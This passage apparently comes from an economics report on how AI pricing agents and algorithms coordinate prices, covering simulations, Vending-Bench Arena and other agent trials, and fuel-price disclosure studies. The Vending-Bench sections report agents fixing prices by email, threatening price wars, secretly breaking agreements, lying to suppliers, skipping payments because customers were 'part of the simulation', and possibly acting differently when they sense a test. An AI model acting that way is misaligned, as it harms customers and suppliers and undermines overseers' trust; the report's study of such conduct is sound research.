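This is a large effect, but neither price serves the sellers well. The price of $2.31 is well above the monopoly price for two sellers, so each would collect only about 14 percent of the monopoly gain, much like Lee's GPT agents. At $1.04, each would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit. A law against collusion doesn't require prices that low, and few firms would voluntarily keep an instruction that produced them. GPT-5-mini also charged about $1.05 without the instruction when both agents were impatient, even though the most profitable price for each was far higher. Perhaps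 the model prices as if it were in a price war whenever a market lacks long-run cooperation.

Other attempts had weaker results. Garra warned DeepSeek-V3.1 in its prompt that the market was being monitored, and tested two other remedies that didn't rely on the prompt. One was a penalty inspired by Harrington's work on damages in cartel cases. When prices were above the competitive level, a program reduced each seller's profit by an amount that grew with past overcharges and the chance of detection. The agents saw only their reduced profits. The other was a third seller that chose random prices around $1.47. Garra ran each remedy seven times with each of the two prompts that Fish and colleagues had used.

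| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Profit-prompt runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | 0 of 7 |

With the profit prompt, every remedy lowered prices, and adding a third seller lowered them most. Ordinary competition explains part of that drop, since a third seller reduces the competitive price from $1.47 to $1.38, but the agents charged less than $1.38.

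The hidden penalty worked better than the warning, but it would be hard to copy in a real market. The program had the competitive price and could calculate each overcharge exactly, whereas a real authority would face Turner's problem of not knowing each firm's costs and demand. The differences between the remedies are also uncertain because each cell had only seven runs.

*Institutional AI* (2026) provides another reason to doubt that instructions are enough to prevent collusion. According to Lee's summary, the study used pairs of agents based on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs per condition. A prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Each seller chose how much of two goods to supply, and could make one of them more cheaply than its rival could. Earlier agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had divided this market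 without communicating, each specialising in the good it made more cheaply. Some specialisation of this kind would be efficient even under competition, so coordination is harder to measure in this market than in a pricing game.

It is therefore unclear whether the wording, the model or the market explains why an instruction worked so well for Keppo and colleagues. Testing the same instruction on several models in both markets could show which.

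### What simulated demand leaves out

In all of these studies, the market for differentiated products used the same basic numbers, which Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. The language models' training data may therefore have included this market and what sellers in it "should" do. Fish and colleagues multiplied prices by different amounts, which changes how the market looks but not its structure. Bichler and colleagues' market for identical goods is better evidence that memory doesn't fully explain the high prices, because prices stayed high there with different numbers.

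The formula also makes customers fairly loyal. If both sellers charge $1.80 and one cuts its price by 1 percent, the other loses about 3 percent of its sales. Musolff found that a seller in that position on Amazon loses more than half. If the goods are identical, it loses all of them. The simulations produced high prices both with fairly loyal customers and with identical goods, but real marketplaces lie between these extremes, and their customers also differ in how much they search.

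Demand in most of these experiments never changes. When an agent sells less, either its own price or a rival's must be responsible. A real shop might just have had a slow week, which is how price wars can start by mistake. According to Garra, Fish and colleagues' main results survived when they added random noise, but the other studies didn't test this in their main experiments. Costs were constant as well, nobody ran out of stock, and apart from Garra's random seller no new competitor could enter. (The next section covers trials in which agents trade real or realistic goods.)

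All sellers in these markets also set prices at the same time, once per round. This removes the differences in speed that raised prices in Brown and MacKay's model, as well as the advantage of committing to a rule.

Finally, no owner was monitoring the agents. The Gemini agents that got stuck at $3.00 earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. A shopkeeper who saw those results would probably have changed the price or replaced the agent.

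## Trials in which AI agents buy and sell

The simulated sellers in the previous section could do little more than set prices. An agent that runs a business also orders stock, negotiates with suppliers and handles complaints, and it may be able to message its competitors. Since 2025, several organisations have tested agents in this wider role, some in simulations and some with real goods and money.

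Agents affected prices in these trials in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some agreed on a price with competitors by email. Some followed a competitor's price without discussing it, which can be either coordination or ordinary competition. Others bargained better than the agent or person on the other side of the deal, which changes what the buyer pays but doesn't coordinate prices among sellers.

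### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has published a series of trials with simulated vending machines. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. The agent finds wholesalers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some of the simulated suppliers overcharge or cheat. Under the agent's instructions, only its final bank balance counts.

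In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so competition should push prices close to cost, as in Bichler and colleagues' market for identical goods.

The table lists the rounds of 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models, Moonshot Kimi, and xAI Grok.

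| Round | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and three rivals | Opus 4.6 recruited all three |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 took part in some |
| June (five games) | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July (six games) | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in every game |
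| September (four games) | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

In February, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World. Nobody had told it to. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in a talk summarised by AI Engineer that an ordinary business goal can be enough to make such strategies attractive.

The agents' notes show that they colluded deliberately. Before Opus 4.8 accepted one proposal, it considered whether a rival might report it, and decided that the rules didn't forbid "tacit price coordination". The coordination was in fact explicit, since the agents had agreed on the price in messages. Opus 4.8 then raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent and wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price. On other occasions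 it refused to collude, apparently to avoid a penalty.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", because both sellers were losing money by undercutting each other a penny at a time.

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two equally collusive models would differ by this much about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal, but the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

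### The $2.15 price floor

In the July round, each of the three agents knew its rivals were AI models but saw them only under human names. They all paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026).

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report the move because it was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the agents' "management" and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

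An example shows why the agreement was so fragile. Suppose 30 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns a profit of 65 cents on each of ten bottles, or $6.50 a day. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others match that price the next day, all three then earn $6.40 a day. The seller that cut its price now loses only ten cents a day compared with keeping to the agreement, so it would take 127 days of matched prices to cancel its gain.

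Opus 5's matching of the cut was therefore ordinary competition, not punishment. By the reasoning in the first section, the others would have had to threaten a price war of about two days to deter a cut that they could answer after one day. The matching saved customers only a cent, and they still paid 43 percent more than the drink had cost the sellers. If people had sent such emails, they would have been fixing prices, even though nobody kept the promise for long.

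TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over the whole round, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. In one case, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started wholesaling and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. That would make a price agreement easier to keep, because a seller that cut its price could lose the discount.

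It isn't clear that the agreements made the sellers richer. Opus 5 finished the July games with about $7,000, 37 percent less than it made running a machine alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, 23 percent less. (Some news reports, such as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), give $11,182 for Opus 5, but that is its solo score.) In September, when nobody colluded, the three models made between 12 and 27 percent less than they had alone. So the sellers that formed cartels seem to have lost at least as much to competition as those that didn't.

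The comparison is rough because there were few games and the locations may have differed. The July sellers might also have done even worse without their agreements. Andon Labs could test this by running the same models with email between them switched off.

### Why the next model refused

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Its predecessor had colluded in every game two months earlier. If real sellers used such agents, a routine model update could start or end a cartel without the sellers deciding to do so.

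The September result is encouraging, but it comes from only four games, and all three models in them declined to fix prices. It therefore doesn't show how any of them would behave alongside a rival as prone to price-fixing as Fable 5. Refusing an agreement also doesn't rule out tacit collusion, since the agents in the previous section kept prices high without exchanging messages.

High prices in the Arena didn't always come from coordination. Opus 4.8 sometimes charged far more for a Coke than its competitors did and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, explaining this as "premium positioning". An economist who saw only the posted price might mistake this poor pricing for collusion.

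Several features of the Arena probably make misconduct more likely than it would be in a real business. The instructions reward only profit. In tests of an earlier Claude model, they also included a threat to shut down agents that underperformed, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page based on Anthropic's safety documentation. In July the agents could write to management, but management gave every report the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

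The models also often identified their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". This could make collusion more common in tests than in business, or less common if a model behaves better when it treats its situation as a test. According to TechFeed, Petersson thinks nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real operations, so their awareness of a test does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

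### Lying to suppliers

All three models in the September round deceived their suppliers, but none colluded with its competitors. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told another supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also invented quotes.

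These lies made stock cheaper for the agents that told them, and some of the saving may have reached customers if competition between the machines was strong. A price agreement raises the prices customers pay, so a count of "misbehaviour" that combines the two is a poor guide to retail prices.

Bargaining skill also varied between versions of the same model. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. But the suppliers were simulated, and lying is more profitable with a supplier that believes any quote it hears than with a wholesaler who asks for an invoice.

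### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market on the company's Slack in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language. Nobody could step in, and the agents made deals without asking the employees for approval.

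The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Afterwards, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three other copies of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of the four copies, a coin toss decided whether a person's agent used Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

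Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they mostly cancel out when both sides use Opus. By these estimates, the price would then be only about 23 cents higher than if both sides used Haiku. A cartel's customers can't undo an overcharge as easily by getting a better agent.

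Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a real preference.

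Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. In the pricing experiments of the previous section, by contrast, changing a few words in the instructions could change prices substantially. One explanation is that an agent in Project Deal needed another agent to agree to its price, whereas a seller in a pricing game can raise its price on its own.

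Project Deal provides little evidence about coordination among sellers. Most of the goods were one-off items, which meant that few sellers competed to supply the same thing. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice.

### Hundreds of agents in one market

*Magentic Marketplace* describes a larger simulated market, built by Microsoft's researchers, in which agents act for customers and for businesses such as restaurants. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with several of them about details such as menus and parking, and places an order with one. The first experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

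*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) measured how much customers valued what they bought, minus what they paid. It found that the best models came close to the highest possible total only when the search step worked ideally, and that results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality.

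The study was about how well customers' agents choose, and didn't test whether businesses coordinate. Its result could still matter for prices. If a customer's agent takes the first acceptable offer, a restaurant that cuts its price wins few extra orders, and prices can stay high even though every restaurant acts alone. (The next section covers how buyers' search affects sellers.)

### Agents with real customers

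In trials with real customers, agents have mostly lost money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had one machine and no competing agent, and customers could write to Claude. They talked it into discounts, and it kept charging $3 for a soft drink that employees could take for free from a nearby fridge. The shop lost money. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that when a similar agent ran a shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

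Newer models still have the problem. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. One sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and most of the agents chose to sleep more than half the time.

Andon Labs ran a similar test with current models at the end of November. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a combined loss of about $2,740. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little.

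Three days is a short time for a new business to find customers, and an established shop that hands its pricing to an agent already has them. These trials are therefore better evidence about starting a business than about pricing in an established one. Cartels like the Arena's have not yet appeared in the trials with real customers, where no two competent agents competed to sell the same goods.

### How much commerce agents conduct, and what people still approve

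There seem to be no official statistics on how much AI agents bought and sold in 2026. Surveys of "AI use" in retail wouldn't provide this figure, because they can put a shop that drafts product descriptions with a chatbot in the same category as one whose agent sets prices.

Company publications suggest that agents often do the preparation while people keep control of particular steps. In Anthropic's blueprint for commerce agents, which Bichler and colleagues cite, a merchant's agent connects to the catalogue, stock, prices and promotions. The agent can prepare a price change, but an operator has to approve it. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, customers had to confirm each order.

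Some agents already have more freedom. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents running them chose the stock, prices and suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), while people helped with ordering and restocking. In Project Deal, the agents even closed the sales, though Anthropic said it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

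An approval step can weaken coordination by slowing an agent's response to a rival's price cut. The delay also makes it harder for the agent to compete by undercutting rivals, so the step could raise or lower prices overall.

Having a person approve prices is less useful as a check on agreements with competitors. Apartment managers reportedly accept most of the rents their software recommends, and a shopkeeper has even less reason to reject an increase that looks profitable. Someone who sees only the proposed price of $2.15 can't tell whether the agent worked it out from past sales or agreed on it with a competitor by email.

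## How price comparison by buyers affects coordination

The agents in the previous section mostly worked for sellers. Shopping agents work for customers, and may search, compare, negotiate or buy for them. They could make comparing prices almost effortless, which could lower prices or raise them. Websites and apps have already made comparison much easier, and prices fell in some markets and rose in others.

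### Why public prices can help either side

Public prices help buyers find the cheapest seller, so a seller that charges too much loses more customers. Public prices also help sellers notice each other's price cuts, which makes undercutting less profitable. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) combines the two effects in a model of competing fuel stations. The example below simplifies that model and assumes a price war ends after a day instead of lasting forever.

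Two stations together sell 10,000 litres a day. Half the drivers know both prices, and the rest pick a station at random. A station gains 500 litres a day from the other for each cent its price is lower. The competitive margin is then 10 cents a litre.

Suppose both stations charge a margin of 15 cents, and each takes eight days to notice a price cut by the other. The most profitable cut is 2.5 cents, which earns a station about €31 more a day, or €250 over eight days. A one-day price war at the competitive margin costs it the same €250, so 15 cents is the highest margin the stations can sustain.

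| Drivers who know both prices | Time to notice a price cut | Competitive margin | Highest margin the stations can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 days | 10 cents | 15 cents |
| 50% | 4 days | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| 67% | 4 days | 7.5 cents | 15 cents |
| 100% | 4 days | 5 cents | 10 cents |

If a price website halves the time stations take to notice a rival's price cut but drivers ignore the website, the margin can rise to 20 cents. The website lowers the margin only if it also raises the share of informed drivers above two-thirds.

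### Chile, where margins rose

In 2012 Chile required fuel stations to post their prices on a government website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change. The site covered Santiago from March and the whole country by July. Because regions joined in stages, Luco could use data from six cities to compare stations already on the site with stations not yet on it.

Margins rose by about 9 percent, or 6.5 pesos a litre, and by similar amounts at all four major brands. Regions with and without the website could be compared for only five months, because after that every region had it. But dropping any one city from the data still gave an increase of 8 to 11 percent.

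The effect varied within the country, with margins rising by around 12 percent in the poorest areas and falling by 4 percent in the richest. Luco also had data on where people used a smartphone app to look up fuel prices. Margins rose with the number of searches per resident up to a point and then fell, so drivers benefited only where many people searched. Some of the searches may have come from station managers checking on competitors, which could explain the initial rise.

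Luco concludes that searching, not income, explains the difference between rich and poor areas. This conclusion is less certain than the average effect, because when Luco accounted for searches, the estimated effect of income became less precise but stayed about the same size.

Drivers had little reason to compare prices. Someone who filled a 50-litre tank every week would have saved between $8 and $38 a year by always choosing the cheapest station nearby. The average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013. A shopping agent could change this, because even $8 a year is worth saving if the search takes no effort.

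### Germany, where prices probably fell

German stations have had to report their prices since 2013. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compares these stations with stations in France, which introduced a similar rule in 2007. The data on German prices before the rule came from millions of reports that drivers had sent to an app.

The study found that disclosure lowered petrol prices by about 2.7 percent and diesel prices by about 1.8 percent. Stations' margins fell by around three cents a litre for petrol and two for diesel, which are large drops compared with the average gross margin of about 11 cents.

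One likely reason for the difference from Chile is that German sellers had little left to learn, because the large oil companies already required their stations to check local competitors' prices several times a day. Drivers learned a lot from the new data. Within a year, 44 apps and websites were showing it, Montag wrote in ProMarket, and developers could get it more easily than in Chile.

Diesel prices provide a further test. Diesel drivers covered about twice the distance of petrol drivers, so they had more reason to look for cheap fuel. Even before the rule, they sent the app 64 percent more price reports per car. If disclosure works by informing drivers, it should affect diesel prices less, and it did. The same stations sell both fuels, so differences between sellers can't explain the smaller effect.

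The effect also weakened with time. It was largest in January 2014, as the initial burst of public interest in fuel apps was ending, and then settled between 1 and 2 percent. When local radio stations in Bavaria began to broadcast the lowest prices, prices in their area fell further. The published version of the study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), adds that disclosure works better where there are more sellers.

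Studies disagree on whether disclosure lowered German fuel prices. Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017), in *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline prices*, used data from 27 European countries and found that it had raised them. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, used data up to 2018 and found the opposite, a fall of two to three cents a litre.

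Both newer studies give more weight to comparison stations or countries whose prices had previously moved like Germany's, which should make their results more reliable. Montag and colleagues also found a fall when they compared Germany with the rest of the EU, so the choice of France doesn't explain their result.

The German result may not hold now that software sets many prices. Staff who check competitors a few times a day take hours to notice a price cut, while software connected to the public data takes minutes. Sellers would therefore learn more from disclosure today than they did in 2013. Easier comparison also doesn't always lower margins. Germany's noon rule made the hours with low prices easier to find, but Jung and colleagues found that margins rose.

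Evidence from other markets is mixed too. In Denmark, publishing the prices of ready-mixed concrete raised them, and the government soon stopped publishing them. According to Luco's review of earlier studies, margins fell by 20 percent because of signs on Italian motorways that showed the prices at nearby petrol stations. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate through a price disclosure system. A study that ends after a year or two could easily miss coordination that develops this slowly.

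### Showing only the cheapest stations

Austria's price apps show only the cheapest half of stations, which rewards low prices. This rule also discourages a station from being the first to raise its price, since the apps would stop showing it until others followed.

In a statement to the German parliament, *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung im Ausschuss für Wirtschaft und Energie*, Haucap (2026) recommended that Germany copy this rule. Haucap compared it to shops competing for the first page of Google results and cited work by the economist Simon Martin.

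An earlier version of that work, *Market Transparency and Consumer Search* (Martin, 2020), modelled the German fuel market and estimated what would happen if apps hid some prices. Drivers did best when they saw only the cheapest 20 percent, which cut their spending by 1.2 percent, or just under two cents a litre at a price of €1.50. Hiding more prices than that made drivers worse off, because they could no longer find a station that suited them.

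These are predictions for a rule that Germany hasn't tried. The Austrian evidence is less encouraging. Bernhardt and colleagues found that Austria's 2011 limit on price increases lowered petrol prices at first, but later transparency measures reversed this and prices ended up higher. Because they studied those measures as a group, we can't tell what the cheapest-half rule would have done on its own.

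### Sellers who coordinate on advertising

On Amazon, a seller chooses a price and a bid for a sponsored place near the top of the search results. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that choose both. They took the market from the language-model experiments, where the competitive price is $1.47, and added one sponsored place. Some shoppers look only at the sponsored product, and the others compare both products. The winning bidder pays for each click, and a sale takes two clicks.

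If every shopper looks only at the sponsored product, the seller who wins the sponsored spot has no competitor, so both sellers bid a lot for it. Advertising then costs almost 70 cents per sale, and the competitive price rises to about $2.10. At that price, 41 of every 100 shoppers buy.

If both sellers cut their bids equally, each still wins the place half the time, so they lose no customers and save money on every sale. With no advertising cost, the most profitable price would be $1.80, and 69 of every 100 shoppers would buy. Sellers who coordinate on lower bids therefore have a reason to lower their prices too.

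If every shopper compares both products, the sponsored place is worth nothing, so coordination saves no advertising costs and only raises prices. The table shows what Zhao and Berman's formulas imply for markets between these extremes.

| Shoppers who look only at the sponsored product | Competitive price, including advertising | Price that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.47 | $1.93 |
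| 50% | $1.72 | $1.86 |
| 80% | $1.92 | $1.83 |
| 100% | $2.10 | $1.80 |

The price under full coordination equals the price under competition when about 70 percent of shoppers look only at the sponsored product. Above that share, the price under full coordination is lower.

The learning programs coordinated only partially. When all shoppers compared prices, the programs charged $1.70 and collected about 80 percent of the extra profit available from coordinating. When few shoppers did, prices fell below the competitive level, but the programs collected only 30 to 40 percent of the extra profit. The programs had data on each other's prices but not bids, and adding the bids changed little.

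In this model, shoppers pay less when they compare more, even though coordination becomes more harmful relative to competition. When everyone compared, the programs charged $1.70, which is lower than either price in the last two rows of the table.

Zhao and Berman also looked for the pattern in real prices. From April 2024 to April 2025, they collected Amazon's results for 2,382 search terms every three hours. They used how sales changed with a product's position on the page to estimate how far down shoppers looked. They didn't know who used pricing software, so they counted a product as algorithmically priced if its price moved with the market average. About 31 percent of products met this test, although some of those prices may have moved together because the sellers' costs did.

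Where shoppers looked at few products, prices were about $25 lower in markets with many apparent algorithm users than in markets with few. Where shoppers looked at many products, prices were about $2 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The $25 difference seems too large for the mechanism to explain. At the average suggested bid of $1.39 a click, a seller that stopped paying for clicks altogether would save $25 per sale only if each sale took 18 clicks. The markets probably differ in what they sell, even within the broad product categories that the study controlled for. Zhao and Berman describe the evidence as correlational, and it supports the simulation only weakly.

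### How a marketplace's ranking can protect high prices

A marketplace decides which products shoppers see first, so it can make a price cut more or less profitable. Whether it benefits from lower prices depends on how it charges sellers. Suppose the two cable shops from the first section sell through a marketplace that takes either 10 percent of their profit or €1 per cable, and that this fee doesn't affect their prices.

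| Prices | Cables sold a day | Fee at 10% of profit | Fee at €1 per cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge €10 | 12 | €7.20 | €12.00 |
| One cuts its price to €8.50 | 13.5 | €6.75 | €13.50 |
| Both charge €8 | 16 | €6.40 | €16.00 |

A marketplace that takes a share of profit loses money when one shop undercuts the other. It can prevent this by moving the cheaper shop down the page, so that the price cut no longer attracts enough customers to be profitable. A marketplace that charges a fee per cable sold gains from the price cut and should move the cheaper shop up.

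Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* simulates a platform whose own learning algorithm chooses which products to feature. When the platform charged a fee on profit, it learned to punish undercutting, which helped the sellers' algorithms collude, but when it charged a fee on the quantity sold, it prevented collusion. A platform that also sold its own products could get the other sellers to charge high prices and still take most of the profit. Separating the platform's sales and marketplace divisions helped, but didn't fully restore competition when the fee was a share of revenue.

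Amazon typically takes 15 percent of revenue, which puts it between the two cases. In the cable market, total revenue is slightly higher at €8 than at €10, so a revenue fee would give the platform a small incentive to favour the lower price.

A marketplace can also respond through advertising. In Zhao and Berman's simulation, raising the minimum bid for the sponsored place backfired because the sellers' programs learned to bid below it. Raising the commission increased the marketplace's profit, and shoppers still paid less than under competition. But Berman told Knowledge at Wharton that a marketplace that supplies sellers with such algorithms might be accused of helping them collude.

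A shopping agent also ranks products, so the same question applies to its provider. A provider that earns more when its customers pay more has a reason to overlook price cuts.

### What matters about a shopping agent

The number of sellers an agent checks may matter more than how easily it can check them. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* tended to accept the first proposal they received, even though they could easily have asked for another. To a seller, such an agent is much like a shopper who sees only the sponsored product. Sellers would compete to be first and pass the cost on to their customers.

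If buyers checked every seller, the competitive price would fall, but this wouldn't necessarily prevent coordination. Bichler and colleagues simulated a market for identical goods in which every customer bought from the cheapest seller, and some pairs of agents still kept prices close to the maximum. Even when customers are well informed, a price cut wins few of them if other sellers can match it at once.

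Price comparison by shopping agents can also lower prices for people without agents, but only if sellers can't recognise the agents' searches. In the theoretical model that Montag and colleagues use, two sellers offer an identical product that costs them nothing and is worth €10 to every buyer. Buyers who don't compare prices pay €5.49 on average if half of all buyers compare, and €2.75 if 80 percent do. They benefit from other people's searches because sellers can't tell the two groups apart. Sellers who could recognise a shopping agent would offer it a low price and charge everyone else €10.

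Agents that hide price cuts from only some sellers could weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies a fuel market in which competition weakened after a legal settlement cut off one company's access to detailed data on competitors' prices, while the others kept theirs. A company that can't react quickly is in effect committed to its price, like the slow seller in Brown and MacKay's drug market.

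Agents that negotiate private prices could make coordination harder, because sellers can't punish a discount they don't know about. According to a court document quoted by Montero (2026), a member of a European sewing thread cartel described its published prices as "essentially 'fictitious'" because all but very small customers negotiated rebates. Haggling used to be worth the trouble only for large buyers, but an agent could do it for a €10 cable.

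However, the discounts would have to stay private. An agent that gets a better price by saying "your competitor offered me €8.50" reveals one seller's discount to another. The company behind a popular shopping agent would know the private prices of thousands of sellers. If it sold them that information, they could watch each other more closely than any public price website has allowed.

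## How far the field findings carry over to markets run by agents

No field study yet covers a market where general-purpose agents set prices. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such pricing was too recent to have produced much public data, although Delta Air Lines had announced that generative AI was setting some of its domestic fares. Any forecast therefore has to start from evidence on fuel stations, online shops and apartment buildings. These markets differ from agent-run ones in several ways, some of which would make coordination more likely among agents and others less likely.

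### Nine conditions compared

The table gives the closest field evidence on each condition that affects coordination.

| Condition | Closest field evidence | Likely effect among agents | How directly it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Fuel margins rose with two or three stations; resetting on Amazon worked with fewer than six serious competitors | More coordination with fewer sellers | Directly in small local markets |
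| Public or private prices | Disclosure raised fuel margins in Chile and probably lowered prices in Germany | More coordination if agents see rivals' prices | Partly |
| Speed of reaction | German stations that matched price cuts at once; fast and slow drug retailers | More coordination where people now set prices by hand | Directly, if prices are public |
| Similarity of goods | Fuel; identical products on Amazon | Unclear | Partly |
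| Shared vendor or model | Apartment rents | More coordination if a vendor pools data; little sign of it from a shared model | Directly for vendors, not for models |
| Ability to communicate | None for software | More coordination | Evidence only from trials |
| Human approval | Apartment managers accepted most recommendations | Slightly less coordination | Partly |
| Ease of entry | None; entry is slow in fuel and apartments | Less coordination where entry is easy | Untested |
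| Contact across many markets | None | More coordination if the markets differ | Untested |

The simulations and the fuel and Amazon studies agree best on the number of sellers, mostly showing higher prices when there are fewer. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, three agents charged 36 percent more than the competitive price for two sellers, while five charged only 3 percent more. However, four agents in Bichler and colleagues' simulations held the highest possible price in a single run. A village with two agent-run fuel stations closely resembles the markets Assad and colleagues studied, so their finding applies there almost directly.

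A marketplace with forty sellers of the same cable is much less like the markets in the field studies. But the relevant number is how many sellers compete for each customer. If shopping agents ask only three shops for a price, the forty sellers may compete about as hard as three would.

Having many sellers also doesn't protect customers from prices that are high by mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies software that estimates demand with a faulty model and then charges the best price for that estimate. It simulates a Boston rental market with 801 apartments, each run as an independent firm.

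The effect of public prices depends on the software. Bichler and colleagues' language-model agents charged much more when they could see rivals' prices. The same information helped customers when conventional learning programs used it. Two programs that included the rival's price in their calculations settled near cost within 10,000 rounds, while markets without such programs took a median of about 600,000. Price transparency may therefore affect markets run by agents in the opposite direction from what a study of older programs would suggest.

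Agents' faster reactions will make little difference in fuel and online retail, where repricing software has already cut reaction times from about a day to minutes. In the first section's example with identical goods, undercutting gains a seller 50 if the rival takes a day to react and about 0.35 if the rival takes ten minutes. An agent that reacts in ten seconds can therefore remove only the last 0.35. Faster reactions would matter more where people still set prices by hand and competitors can see those prices.

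Agents may, however, reach high prices sooner. In an early draft of the German study, margins took about a year to start rising. In Lee's simulations, most of the markets where prices settled did so within about 30 rounds, which is a month for a shop that reprices once a day.

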